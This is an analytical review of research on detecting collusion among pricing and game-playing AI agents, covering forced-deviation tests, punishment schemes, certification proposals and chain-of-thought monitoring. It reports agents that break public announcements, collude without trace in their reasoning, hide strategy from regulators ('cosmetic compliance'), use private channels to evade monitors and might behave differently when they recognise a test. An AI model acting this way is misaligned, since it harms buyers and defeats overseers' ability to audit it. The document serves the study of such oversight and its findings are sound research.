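Hartline and colleagues considered this alternative and rejected it for their purpose. In their view, sellers who pass up a profitable price cut because they expect rivals to react are colluding, so a measure that lets them pass would miss the conduct the audit is meant to catch. This is consistent with Harrington's definition, under which expected retaliation makes an arrangement collusive. Hartline and colleagues do not treat a failed audit as proof of collusion, since an algorithm may fail because it is bad at maximising profit. They argue that regulators can still require every seller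 to pass, because algorithms that can pass are readily available.

This reply is convincing for sellers, whom the public expects to compete. But the two programs sharing a network connection also each have a regret of 200 after 100 rounds of holding back, and their owner would be worse off if they eliminated that regret.

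## What does a forced defection reveal that ordinary play does not?

If collusion depends on how agents would react to one another, a record of play without defections lacks the most important evidence. An investigator who controls one agent can get that evidence by making the agent defect and recording how the other responds. This is called a deviation test.

### The test step by step

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the investigator proceeds as follows:

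1. She lets the agents play until their moves settle into a pattern.
2. She saves the state of the game, including each agent's memory, and makes a second copy of it.
3. In the copy, she forces one agent to defect for a single round and then lets it choose its own moves again.
4. She continues both versions and records how the other agent's moves differ between them, and how long the old pattern takes to return.
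5. She calculates whether the defection paid.

For the last step she compares the defector's payoffs in the two versions,

gain = Σ δᵗ(u′ₜ − uₜ),

where u′ₜ is its payoff t rounds after the forced defection and uₜ is its payoff in the same round of the untouched version.

Suppose two pairs have the same record of unbroken cooperation. In one pair, both agents cooperate whatever happens. In the other, any defection leads both agents to defect for two rounds, after which they cooperate again. The forced defector's payoffs are then:

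| Rounds since the forced defection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pair, untouched | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Partner always cooperates | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect for two rounds | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

At δ = 0.9, the defection gains 2 points in the first pair. In the second, it loses 1.42 points (2 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −1.42). If the investigator had stopped watching that pair after round 1, she would have calculated a gain of 0.2 points and wrongly concluded that the defection was beneficial.

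### How long must punishment last?

A defection against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 that comes only once. Each later round of mutual defection brings 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Punishment lasting k rounds therefore deters defection when

2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 2.

One round of punishment deters defection only if the discount factor δ is at least 1, so it never deters a player who discounts the future at all. Two rounds deter defection if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ ≥ (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

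| Rounds of mutual defection | Smallest δ at which they deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | None below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.519 |
| For ever | 0.5 |

Most of the deterrent effect comes from the first few rounds of punishment, so agents can punish briefly, return to cooperation and still make defection unprofitable. Tit-for-tat can deter with a single round of retaliation only because the defector has already gone back to cooperating and so earns 0 in that round instead of 1.

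### Pricing programs and the first deviation tests

Calvano and co-authors ran deviation experiments on pairs of pricing programs in their 2020 study of Q-learning, which is also the source of the collusion index. The programs remembered only the previous period's prices and could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them.

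Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment in 100 simulated markets. After the programs had learned for 2.5 million periods, the researchers forced one to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. In the next period, its rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the first program had, and the deviation lost money.

The programs also punished price rises, which a cartel has no need to deter because they send customers to the other seller. Epivent and Lambin had shown in 2024 that Q-learning sellers start price wars even after a rival raises its price. When Tran and Yu forced one program to charge 10% more for a single period, its rival responded with a cut 1.26 times the size of the rise. The programs seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices. Their response still makes undercutting unprofitable, which enforces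 the high price, but it is less specific than "punishing a cheat" suggests.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer looked for punishment among sellers running on GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. According to Tran and Yu, the study used less direct evidence. It examined what the agents wrote, restarted agents with implanted plans, and estimated how closely each seller's price followed its rival's previous price. It estimated that when a rival's price was one dollar lower, the seller's price in the next period was about 10 cents lower under one prompt and 2 cents lower under another.

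Such a correlation is weak evidence of punishment, because a seller who cares only about today's profit also lowers her price when a rival does. Tran and Yu ran the same kind of agent on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it that future profits did not count. The agent had no reason to punish its rival, yet its price moved 21 cents for every dollar change in the rival's price, twice the higher figure for GPT-4.

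### Separating punishment from an ordinary reply

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about the current round defects whatever happened before, so a change in a player's moves after a defection cannot be an ordinary best reply. Tran and Yu use a pricing game from Calvano and co-authors, in which two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit choose their prices freely and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. But in this game, if one seller cuts its price, the other's ordinary best reply is to lower its own price too, by between 29% and 44% of the cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

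Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is significantly larger than a best reply would be and the forced price cut is unprofitable. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and future random draws, and force one seller to cut its price in only one version. Any difference between the two versions should then come from the forced cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has followed 100% of the cut. When Tran and Yu copied markets without forcing a cut, models run on their own servers gave identical answers in 94–98% of cases. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%, which adds noise to the results for those models.

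The deviation test is one of four parts of their audit. To check that it can detect punishment, they ran it on agents they had told to punish. These agents were sellers running on the open model Qwen3-8B, with instructions to hold the monopoly price and respond to a price cut by charging the competitive price for one period. The sellers lowered their prices by 1.72 times the size of the cut, and the cut lost money.

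The researchers also ran the forced-defection test on placebos, agents that cannot collude because they have no rival or no interest in the future. Sellers running on the larger Qwen3-32B followed 51% of a forced price cut, more than a best reply would justify, but a version told to maximise only the current period's profit followed 48%. Without this comparison, an analyst might have mistaken a pricing habit for a threat to punish defection.

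The remaining part changes the units by multiplying every price, cost and profit by ten. This leaves all the equilibria, collusive or not, in the same place relative to the competitive and monopoly prices, so an agent whose relative price moves is following some fixed rule of its own. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers running on Mistral-7B scored 0.75 in the original units and 0.09 in the new ones. The score moved in six of seven such comparisons.

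### Two pairs with the same prices

The clearest result concerns Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning, with its profits as the reward. They trained it against either a copy of itself, a tit-for-tat rival that charged whatever the model had charged in the previous period, or a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods. After training, they paired each resulting model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%.

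| Rival during training | Usual price | Profit, competitive level = 1 | Share of the cut that the other copy followed | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The gain covers nine periods and is measured in units of one period's competitive profit.

The last two pairs charge the same price in nearly every period and earn almost the same profit, so no analysis of their ordinary play could tell them apart. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned that undercutting is unprofitable, so it never undercut. But it had never seen a rival undercut first and had not learned to respond. When it plays a copy of itself, either seller could raise its profit by cutting its price, but neither does. The model trained against the cheater had learned to copy its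 rival's last price, because this was profitable against a rival that soon returned to the high price. When this model plays a copy of itself, the same habit punishes undercutting. Both pairs reach a collusive outcome, but only the pair trained against the cheater has a working reward–punishment scheme, although nobody trained it to have one.

The response to a forced price cut and the gain from it must be interpreted together. In the pair trained by self-play, the cut lost money even though the other agent did not react, because the price was already close to the competitive level and there was little to gain by going lower.

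The enforcement in the last pair is weak. Both copies charge slightly more than a monopolist would, so a price cut of up to 5% is profitable even when the other copy matches it. The result also varied across training runs. Of nine models trained against the cheater with different random seeds, seven kept prices high when paired with themselves, and a 10% cut lost money in only four of those seven. With only nine runs, the estimated rate of four in nine is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 14% to 79%. None of the three models trained against tit-for-tat punished a cut.

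The outcome also depended on what had happened just before the test. When Tran and Yu first held both sellers at a price of 2 for eight periods, a cut that the other seller matched mostly alternated between the two, as a mistake does between tit-for-tat players. Under these conditions, a 10% cut paid off in all but one of the Qwen3 pairs that had trained against the cheater in this way.

Another experiment also supports testing from more than one starting point. In it, the cheater would stop undercutting for ten periods if the model answered with a price war, meaning a price well below the competitive level. A price war would have earned the model more than matching the cut, but each model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never learned to use it. When the researchers replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war during training, all four models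 learned to use it. Three of them used it only in situations like those where it had been forced, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. At the price where two copies of a model settled, these three only matched the cut once, and undercutting was profitable. An auditor who tested only at that price would have missed that they could wage a price war elsewhere.

### High scores without any enforcement

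Tran and Yu's other game is a standard model of trading on private information. Two traders know what an asset is worth and place orders, while other people trade at random. The market price moves with the total of all orders, so the informed traders earn most if both trade less than they would in competition. Here, that is what collusion means, and a trader defects by trading more.

Q-learning programs in this market went 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading. But when one was forced to trade more, the other never reacted, and the deviation was profitable. Programs that ignored the future traded even less. The programs traded too little because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the program then stopped trying it. Correcting the learning rule removed the effect.

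Most of the language models they prompted to trade ignored how much random trading there was, and this alone could produce almost any score. If each of two traders orders b units per unit of the asset's value, its score on the scale from competition (0) to cartel (1) is

4(1 − √2·b/s),

where s is the amount of random trading. With b = 0.88, the score is −6.0 at s = 0.5, −1.0 at s = 1 and 1.5 at s = 2. Real traders running on Qwen3-8B, which ordered roughly this much throughout, scored −5.1, −1.2 and 1.4. The same behaviour thus looks fiercely competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in another. Across 140 deviation tests on traders that had no instruction to punish, only 2 found a significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

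Among nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished defection. After a forced 10% price cut, its sellers lowered their own prices by 101% of the cut, whereas a best reply would have lowered them by 37% of it. But only two of eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

The researchers rebuilt one of these two sessions with the same prices, history and written plans, but told the model that only the current period's profit mattered. The model then lowered its price by 40% of the cut, about what a best reply would be, although its written plan was still to match. This is good evidence that the original response depended on future profit, though it comes from four forced cuts in one session chosen for its high prices. The deviator lost almost exactly as much in both versions, partly because its own later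 prices also changed. A loss after a forced cut is therefore not enough to show that a rival punished the deviator.

### Power stations with market power

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, applied similar tests to a market with more than two sellers, in which four generators bid to supply electricity across a small network. Each generator was run by a program that learned from its own profits and could see the resulting prices at every location, but not the other bids. They trained the programs in 18 versions of the market, varying demand, the differences in the generators' costs and whether the power lines had limited capacity. They then selected three suspicious cases, all with limited line capacity and prices above the competitive level.

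The researchers ran three tests on each case. In the first, they forced one generator to keep making its most profitable bid for several rounds and recorded whether the others lowered their bids and later returned to their earlier ones. In the second, they retrained the programs with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profits. In the third, they let the generators switch to their best replies in turn, to see whether an early gain was followed by lower profits.

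| Case | Response to the forced bids | Response without memory and foresight | Best replies in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals cut their bids, then returned | None | Early gain, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals reacted strongly | None | Early gain, then lower profits for all |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear response | None | No such pattern |

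Seredyński and Tsaousoglou judge the two low-demand cases to be consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high bids in the remaining case to market structure. When power lines are full, some customers can buy only from nearby generators, which can then charge more without coordinating with their rivals. An investigator who looked only at prices would have treated all three cases alike.

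The evidence for collusion in the low-demand cases is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers expected bids to fall once the programs lost their memory and foresight, but bids did not fall consistently. The researchers still counted the test as supporting collusion because the punishment disappeared. But the punishment was almost bound to disappear, since a program with hardly any memory can hardly react to a past deviation. The bids stayed high, which suggests that limited power-line capacity accounted for much of the price in these cases too, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge.

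The study also lacks Tran and Yu's comparison of rivals' reactions with a best reply. Generators may bid lower after losing sales to a cheaper competitor simply because doing so is more profitable at the time. The study makes a reasonable case that these programs learned to respond to deviations, but it does not establish how much of the high price depends on that response.

### Should agents have to pass a test first?

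Riemer and colleagues would not wait for an investigator to suspect a market. Their proposed certification would test every reasoning agent before it makes market decisions. They leave the full design to others but set out some requirements:

- The test scenarios should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- Examiners should judge the prices and profits an agent achieves, not its stated intentions or reasoning.
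- The agent should face a variety of partners, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate should apply to one fixed prompt template. Further training, extra system prompts or changes to the model's activations would void it.

An agent would also have to price close to the competitive equilibrium. Avoiding high profits would not be enough, as one of their experiments shows. Two sellers running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit, in a market where the competitive price is 1.47. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged 1.90, but their collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19 because they priced so badly that they lost sales. A test based on profit alone would have rated the second case as less collusive, although buyers paid more.

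Some critics argue that collusion in small simulated markets may not carry over to real ones, where demand is uncertain, costs differ and competitors come and go. Riemer and colleagues reply that this objection applies to all simulations, and that real markets have predictable seasons and stable competitors, which make coordination easier. Their reply is only partly convincing, because real markets have both features that help coordination and features that hinder it, and nobody has shown which have the stronger effect.

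Others object that tacit collusion is lawful among people. Riemer and colleagues think software sustains it far more reliably than people do, and they reply that treating reasoning agents like human managers would amount to abandoning regulation. This is an argument for changing the law, and its strength depends on how reliably agents collude. In Tran and Yu's results, one of nine prompted models punished undercutting, which suggests that reliability varies a great deal between models.

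Another objection is that courts can already infer coordination from market data and expert testimony. Riemer and colleagues answer that prices may be high for reasons unrelated to collusion, so regulators who judge by effects alone will either miss collusion or punish lawful conduct. The electricity market with full power lines supports their point, but their own certification also judges agents by prices and profits. An examiner could fail an agent for misreading the market, as many of Tran and Yu's agents did, without learning whether it enforces collusion. That may be acceptable if the aim is to protect buyers, but an examiner who wants to know whether an agent would sustain a cartel would need to include forced price cuts.

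The last group of critics expects that technical safeguards, such as adding randomness to decisions, or competition between AI suppliers will solve the problem. They also think certification is premature and would rather monitor agents after deployment. Riemer and colleagues respond that small open models colluded in their experiments despite randomness and instructions not to, that firms have a strong incentive to buy software that raises their profits, and that monitoring works only if violations are visible. However, their own results give technical safeguards some support. Prompts against collusion worked better on GPT-5.4 than on DeepSeek-R1, but adjusting DeepSeek-R1's activations lowered its average price to 1.49, close to the competitive level. The same adjustment in the opposite direction produced the strongest collusion in the study, so they insist that a certified safeguard must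 be difficult to reverse.

### When the test is impractical or misleading

To run a deviation test, the tester must control at least one agent and, in the version with two copies, be able to copy the market. A company can usually do this with its own software, but a regulator examining several firms' programs in a live market usually cannot. Cutting prices in a live market would also affect real customers. Tran and Yu suggest testing in a replica of the market, or comparing similar markets with and without a deviation, though the results would be less precise.

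Price cuts in ordinary play are a poor substitute for a forced defection. Sellers that match undercutting should follow cuts more closely than rises. GPT-5.2's sellers followed 44% of each cut and 18% of each rise, but with eight sessions the difference was not statistically significant. The version whose only goal was current profit also followed cuts, but its prices rose too rarely to allow a comparison.

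Testing with a single forced defection can also miss punishment, because some agents may respond only to large or repeated defections, and others may not notice one. In the trading game, Tran and Yu told some traders to punish whenever total orders looked too large. Random trading triggered this rule so often that the traders regularly punished each other when no one had defected. A real defection therefore made no measurable difference to their behaviour, and the test found no punishment.

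Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars limited their emissions during official tests but not on the road. An agent could price competitively during certification and collude afterwards. Since they found that reasoning text did not reveal collusion, they doubt that it would reveal this strategy either. They suggest using activation probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test, and then steering it away from that representation. Both steps require access to the model's internals.

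A test can give misleading results even if the agent doesn't recognise it as a test. Tran and Yu added one line to their trained models' prompts, "Reference price: 1.34." Twelve of the nineteen Qwen3-0.6B models they tried then charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90% of periods, instead of the high price they had learned to charge. If a replica's prompt differs from the real agent's by even one line, the replica may behave quite differently from the agent in the market.

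## Do agents' words and moves agree when both are measured?

A keyword probe and a behavioural measure must be run on the same games to show how often they agree. No published study appears to have done this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have measured words and moves together in pricing games and team tasks. A few experiments on promises and apologies use games similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't study collusion.

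### Promises, apologies and the next move

Agents that reason before a move nearly always make the move they have just named. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), agents chose between hunting stag together and hunting hare alone. Honest agents named one choice but made the other in only 29 of 12,600 reasoning traces (0.2%).

Agents' statements to other players can be much less reliable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play several games for ten rounds. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive meal because the others share its cost, but everyone earns 3 if all order cheap meals and only 2 if all order expensive ones, which is the Nash equilibrium. The game is therefore a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the agents wrote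 a private plan, announced an order and then placed one.

| Model | Orders that broke the announcement | Usual announcement | Usual order | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | Expensive | Cheap | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 |

A monitor relying on the announcements would have mistaken the cooperating group for the defecting one and vice versa. Reading the private plans would have worked much better, because more than 96% of the broken announcements followed a plan that already stated the real order. The Llama agents' cooperation harmed no other player, so it is not collusion under the harm-based definition, but it shows that public messages can badly misrepresent play.

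Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, compared apologies with the moves that followed them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended, let each copy apologise, showed both copies the apologies and asked for the next move. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, yet defected afterwards even when the other copy cooperated. A keyword probe that counted "sorry" as a sign of restored cooperation would therefore have been wrong about Mistral.

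In a further experiment, an apologising agent could take over some of the other's penalty. When one side had defected and an apology came with compensation, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went on to mutual cooperation, but Claude and Mistral did not. The compensation was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties affected nothing else. The researchers also supplied the previous outcomes, so the agents never built up a pattern of play that could count as collusion.

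Adding messages to a game to provide text to search may also change how the agents play. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran ten-round games between small open models, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, letting the agents exchange one sentence before each move lowered the rate at which they switched moves by 45.8 percentage points and raised mutual cooperation by at least 26 points. Researchers who compare words and moves in games with messages therefore learn little about how the same agents would play in silence.

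### Stated and revealed intent in a pricing game

*Faithful yet Collusive* comes closest to the missing comparison. It tested nine language models, each in a market where every firm ran on a copy of that model. The firms set prices for 300 rounds, knowing their own and their rivals' last prices and their own cumulative profit. They reasoned step by step before each choice and could not send messages. Demand followed the model from Calvano and co-authors that Tran and Yu also used.

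The researchers used two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise its long-run profit, and one added that a lower price might attract the competitor's customers. For each round they then classified the agent's intent twice:

- **Stated intent:** They searched the chain of thought for what they call "lexical indicators" and labelled it competitive, cooperative or neutral. This is a keyword probe with three possible labels, though the paper does not print the word list.
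- **Revealed intent:** They compared the agent's price with its rival's price in the previous round. A clearly lower price counted as competitive, a clearly higher one as cooperative, and anything in between as neutral.

This gives two sets of proportions for each run, S for the stated labels and B for the revealed ones. The researchers measured the gap between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

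JSD = ½ Σ S log₂(S/M) + ½ Σ B log₂(B/M), where M = (S + B)/2

and the sums run over the three labels. A divergence of 0 means that the proportions are identical, and 1 means that they have no label in common.

The price-based coding has a serious weakness for detecting collusion, because a cartel scores better if its agents don't mention what they are doing. Suppose two firms charge the monopoly price in all 300 rounds. Each always matches the other's last price, so every round counts as neutral. If the agents write that they are keeping prices high together, the divergence is 1, the worst possible score, but if they write only "same price again", it is 0.

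The measure also does not account for timing. An agent could write cooperatively while undercutting for 150 rounds, then write competitively while pricing above its rival for another 150. Its words and prices would disagree in every round, but the proportions would match, so the divergence would be 0.

### Which models actually colluded?

The highest two-firm scores on the collusion index were 0.978 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.561 for GPT-5. These figures are too high, since no round should be able to score above 1, the joint maximum, but the appendix lists rounds that reach 1.161.

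The cause seems to be an error in the benchmark profits. The paper gives them as 0.183 per firm at the competitive price and 0.316 at the monopoly price. With the price sensitivity of 0.25 that the paper specifies for the market, the demand formula gives about 0.223 and 0.337. The appendix leaves this parameter out of its formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, and this reproduces 0.183 and 0.316. On the paper's scale, two firms that charge the competitive price therefore score

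(0.223 − 0.183)/(0.316 − 0.183) ≈ 0.30

instead of 0, and two perfect colluders score about 1.16, which matches the highest value in the appendix. The recalculated column below corrects for this. The three-firm benchmarks are almost right and need no correction.

| Model | Two firms, as reported | Two firms, recalculated | Three firms, as reported | Divergence between stated and revealed intent (two firms) |
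|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.359 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.271 | 0.232 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.185 | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.096 | 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | −0.70 | −0.548 | 0.333 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | −1.30 | −0.684 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | −1.38 | Not run | 0.334 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | −1.67 | −0.585 | 0.411 |
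| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | −2.91 | −1.573 | 0.352 |

With two firms, Sonnet still colluded strongly and GPT-5 moderately. Haiku's results differed between the prompts, which its average doesn't show. It earned well above the competitive profit when told only to maximise profit, but below it when the prompt mentioned attracting customers. There were only three runs for each prompt, and their results varied widely.

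### Does the title's claim hold?

The paper's results do not support its subtitle, which states that chain-of-thought monitoring "cannot detect collusion" in pricing agents. According to the paper, Sonnet, the most collusive model, accurately reported its cooperative intent, and a regulator could have recognised the coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. The paper also reports no cooperative language in the reasoning of any of the six open models. Five of those six earned less than the competitive profit wherever they were tested, so a probe had no collusion to detect in them. If these descriptions are right, searching for cooperative terms would have flagged Sonnet without falsely flagging any of those five models.

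Mistral 7B looks like a better example of collusion without words, but the evidence is a small effect in three runs. The model used no cooperative language, and its reported two-firm index is positive, which the paper's main text describes as a marginal exception among the open models. However, the recalculated index is below zero. With three firms, Mistral scored 0.176 under the plain profit prompt and 0.016, practically the competitive level, under the other. The appendix states that all open models scored below −0.4 with two firms, but its own table gives 0.181 for Mistral and −0.298 for Qwen-2.5 14B. The paper also calls the open models' divergence uniformly high, although Mistral's is slightly lower than GPT-5's.

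A low divergence does not show how often an agent stated a cooperative intent. For example, an agent that matched its rival's last price in every round and wrote cooperatively in only 18% of them would score 0.096, the same as Sonnet. The paper doesn't report how many rounds received each label, so readers can't calculate how many colluding runs a keyword probe would have flagged.

The paper's stronger finding comes from comparing the influences that agents mentioned in their reasoning with those detectable in the data. The researchers used a second language model to extract causal claims from the reasoning, such as a competitor's price affecting the agent's own price, then used statistical tests to look for the same links in the recorded prices, demand and profits. GPT-5's claims matched the data best of the nine models, scoring 0.937 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it priced above the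 competitive level. An agent's accurate account of what drives its prices is therefore not evidence that it competes.

Sonnet had the second-worst match, at 0.678, which the researchers take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Another possible explanation is that its prices were stable, since Granger tests can miss real links between prices that barely change. In a representative three-firm run, Sonnet's agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. In another run, they referred to one another in all six possible directions, but the tests found only one of those links. GPT-5's agents went through a price war in the middle of their representative run, and the tests found all six links in five of GPT-5's six three-firm runs. The match may therefore depend on how much an agent's prices vary as well as on how honestly it explains them.

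### Plans and actions in a cooperative team

*Colosseum* measured both what agents said and what they did in tasks where all agents are supposed to work for the team. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims at most one job. The team gains points for completed jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when a job goes to someone badly suited to it or when two agents claim the same job. A coalition can collude by securing the jobs that suit its members at the other agents' expense.

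To detect this from actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret for its choice and compared the two groups:

coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition.

Suppose two coalition members have regrets of 0 and 1, and the other four agents have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The coalition advantage is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The analyst must know who belongs to the coalition to calculate it.

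This measure does not work for the booksellers. Each seller's regret is 2 points per round, the amount it gives up by not undercutting. The buyers have no moves and therefore no regret, so the sellers' coalition advantage would be 0 − 2 = −2, as if they were the victims. Regret falls when colluders take the best options for themselves, but it rises when they collude by each passing up a profitable move.

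GPT-5.4 rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts, and the model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. But the three disagreed considerably about whether agents were trying to deceive or manipulate others.

In the main experiment, which covered 19 models, the researchers gave two agents a private channel. The channel was the only change in one condition, and in the other they also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

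| Change from games without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The paper's main text interprets the first column as hidden collusion, in which agents act together without revealing it in their messages. The statistical tests in its appendix do not support this. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence because chance alone would raise it in about half. Averaged over all models, the advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19) and the rating by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The private channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote than on what they did, and the appendix describes the result as mainly attempted collusion.

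Even "attempted" may be too strong, because on one of the three scales GPT-5.4 used, a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In an example the paper prints from this condition, one agent claims a job, agrees that the other should take a different one and suggests avoiding duplicates, as any sensible colleague might. The researchers also note that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

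The best evidence of hidden collusion comes from GPT-4.1-mini. With 50 repetitions instead of 10, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) and its collusion rating by only 0.13. But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the estimate is probably too high.

The opposite case, collusion on paper, occurred when researchers told agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, to collude. The agents tried to coordinate but gained no significant advantage. The researchers suspected that other agents were taking the good jobs first, so they let the colluders choose first. This made little difference, because the colluders passed over better available options. With only five repetitions, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

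Whether a detector should flag such agents depends on what the investigator wants to find. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* notes that an evaluation can count every attempt as collusion, or only successful attempts. That choice determines whether flagging the Kimi agents is a correct detection or a false positive.

A text monitor can also reduce collusion that agents discuss explicitly among themselves. In another experiment, the researchers told agents running on GPT-5.4-mini to collude and had a second copy of the model read their private channel. When it found two agents dividing up jobs, it reported this on the public channel. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. However, the monitor was told exactly what conduct to look for and could read a channel that real colluders would try to hide.

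Action-based measures also have to track the right agents. In a hospital-scheduling task, some coalitions tried to benefit themselves without reducing the total reward. Those that included the agent in charge of supplies usually succeeded. Because the hospital system performed about as well as it did without collusion, an analyst who tracked only the total reward would have seen nothing unusual.

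### Prices and reasoning under supervision

An agent's words and prices may both change when someone intervenes. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested this in a repeated market with two sellers and three kinds of oversight. A regulator could passively log the agents' decisions, ask an agent to revise a price once, or veto the price.

No intervention worked best for every model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive benchmark, and a request for revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the benchmark under all three interventions. Across the study, a veto reduced the index of excess pricing by 0.89 and a request for revision reduced it by 0.46.

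The agents' notes also suggested that they interpreted the rule differently. In its notes, DeepSeek treated the price cap as a target to overshoot, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just below. Claude wrote about the cap as if it had discovered a fact about the market. A reader of Claude's notes might conclude that it had found the competitive price by itself, but a regulator had been rejecting its higher prices. Neither the notes nor its prices under a veto show how Claude would behave without one.

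Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of text: private notes, a public justification for each price, and a structured form in which the agent could disclose what it was doing. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, which they call cosmetic compliance, the notes contain strategic reasoning that the public justification leaves out. In the other, even the notes do not clearly reveal the strategy. The disclosure form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable across models. They say this is because the agent writes each text for its own purposes and not for an auditor.

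### Four combinations of words and moves

The findings can be sorted by whether the agents' text points to collusion and whether their actions do. Actions count as collusive here if the agents earned more than they would have in competition or gained at the expense of others. No one has forced a price cut in this market with Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, so it is unknown whether they would punish one.

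| | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Said** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two firms; team agents told to collude over a private channel. Text and behavioural methods can both catch this. | Kimi K2 agents that planned to collude but gained little. Only a text method catches the plan. |
| **Not said** | DeepSeek-R1 steered towards high prices; possibly GPT-4.1-mini with a private channel. Only a behavioural method can catch this. | Five of the six open models in the pricing game. Neither method should raise an alarm. |

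The strongest example of an agent colluding without saying so comes from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, where researchers induced this behaviour by steering DeepSeek-R1, and a judge model could not detect the collusion from the reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same behaviour without steering, but the evidence is much weaker. It is therefore well established that collusion can leave no recognisable trace in an agent's reasoning, but much less clear how often this happens when nobody has tampered with the model.

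An agent's place in the table may depend on which text the investigator reads. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents' cooperation was "said" in their private plans but "not said" in their public announcements, which claimed the opposite. The same problem arises with cosmetic compliance in a market. An investigator who reads only the agent's public justifications would put it in the bottom row, and one who also reads its notes would put it in the top row, although its prices are the same.

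## When do behavioural signatures mislead?

Behavioural measures can miss colluders who hide their arrangement in ordinary-looking moves, and can flag innocent agents whose play looks like collusion. Two Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, in 2004 and 2005, produced well-documented examples of both errors.

### Teams that recognised one another

The 2004 tournament marked the twentieth anniversary of a competition run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each entry was a program that played a repeated game against the other entries, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that colluded.

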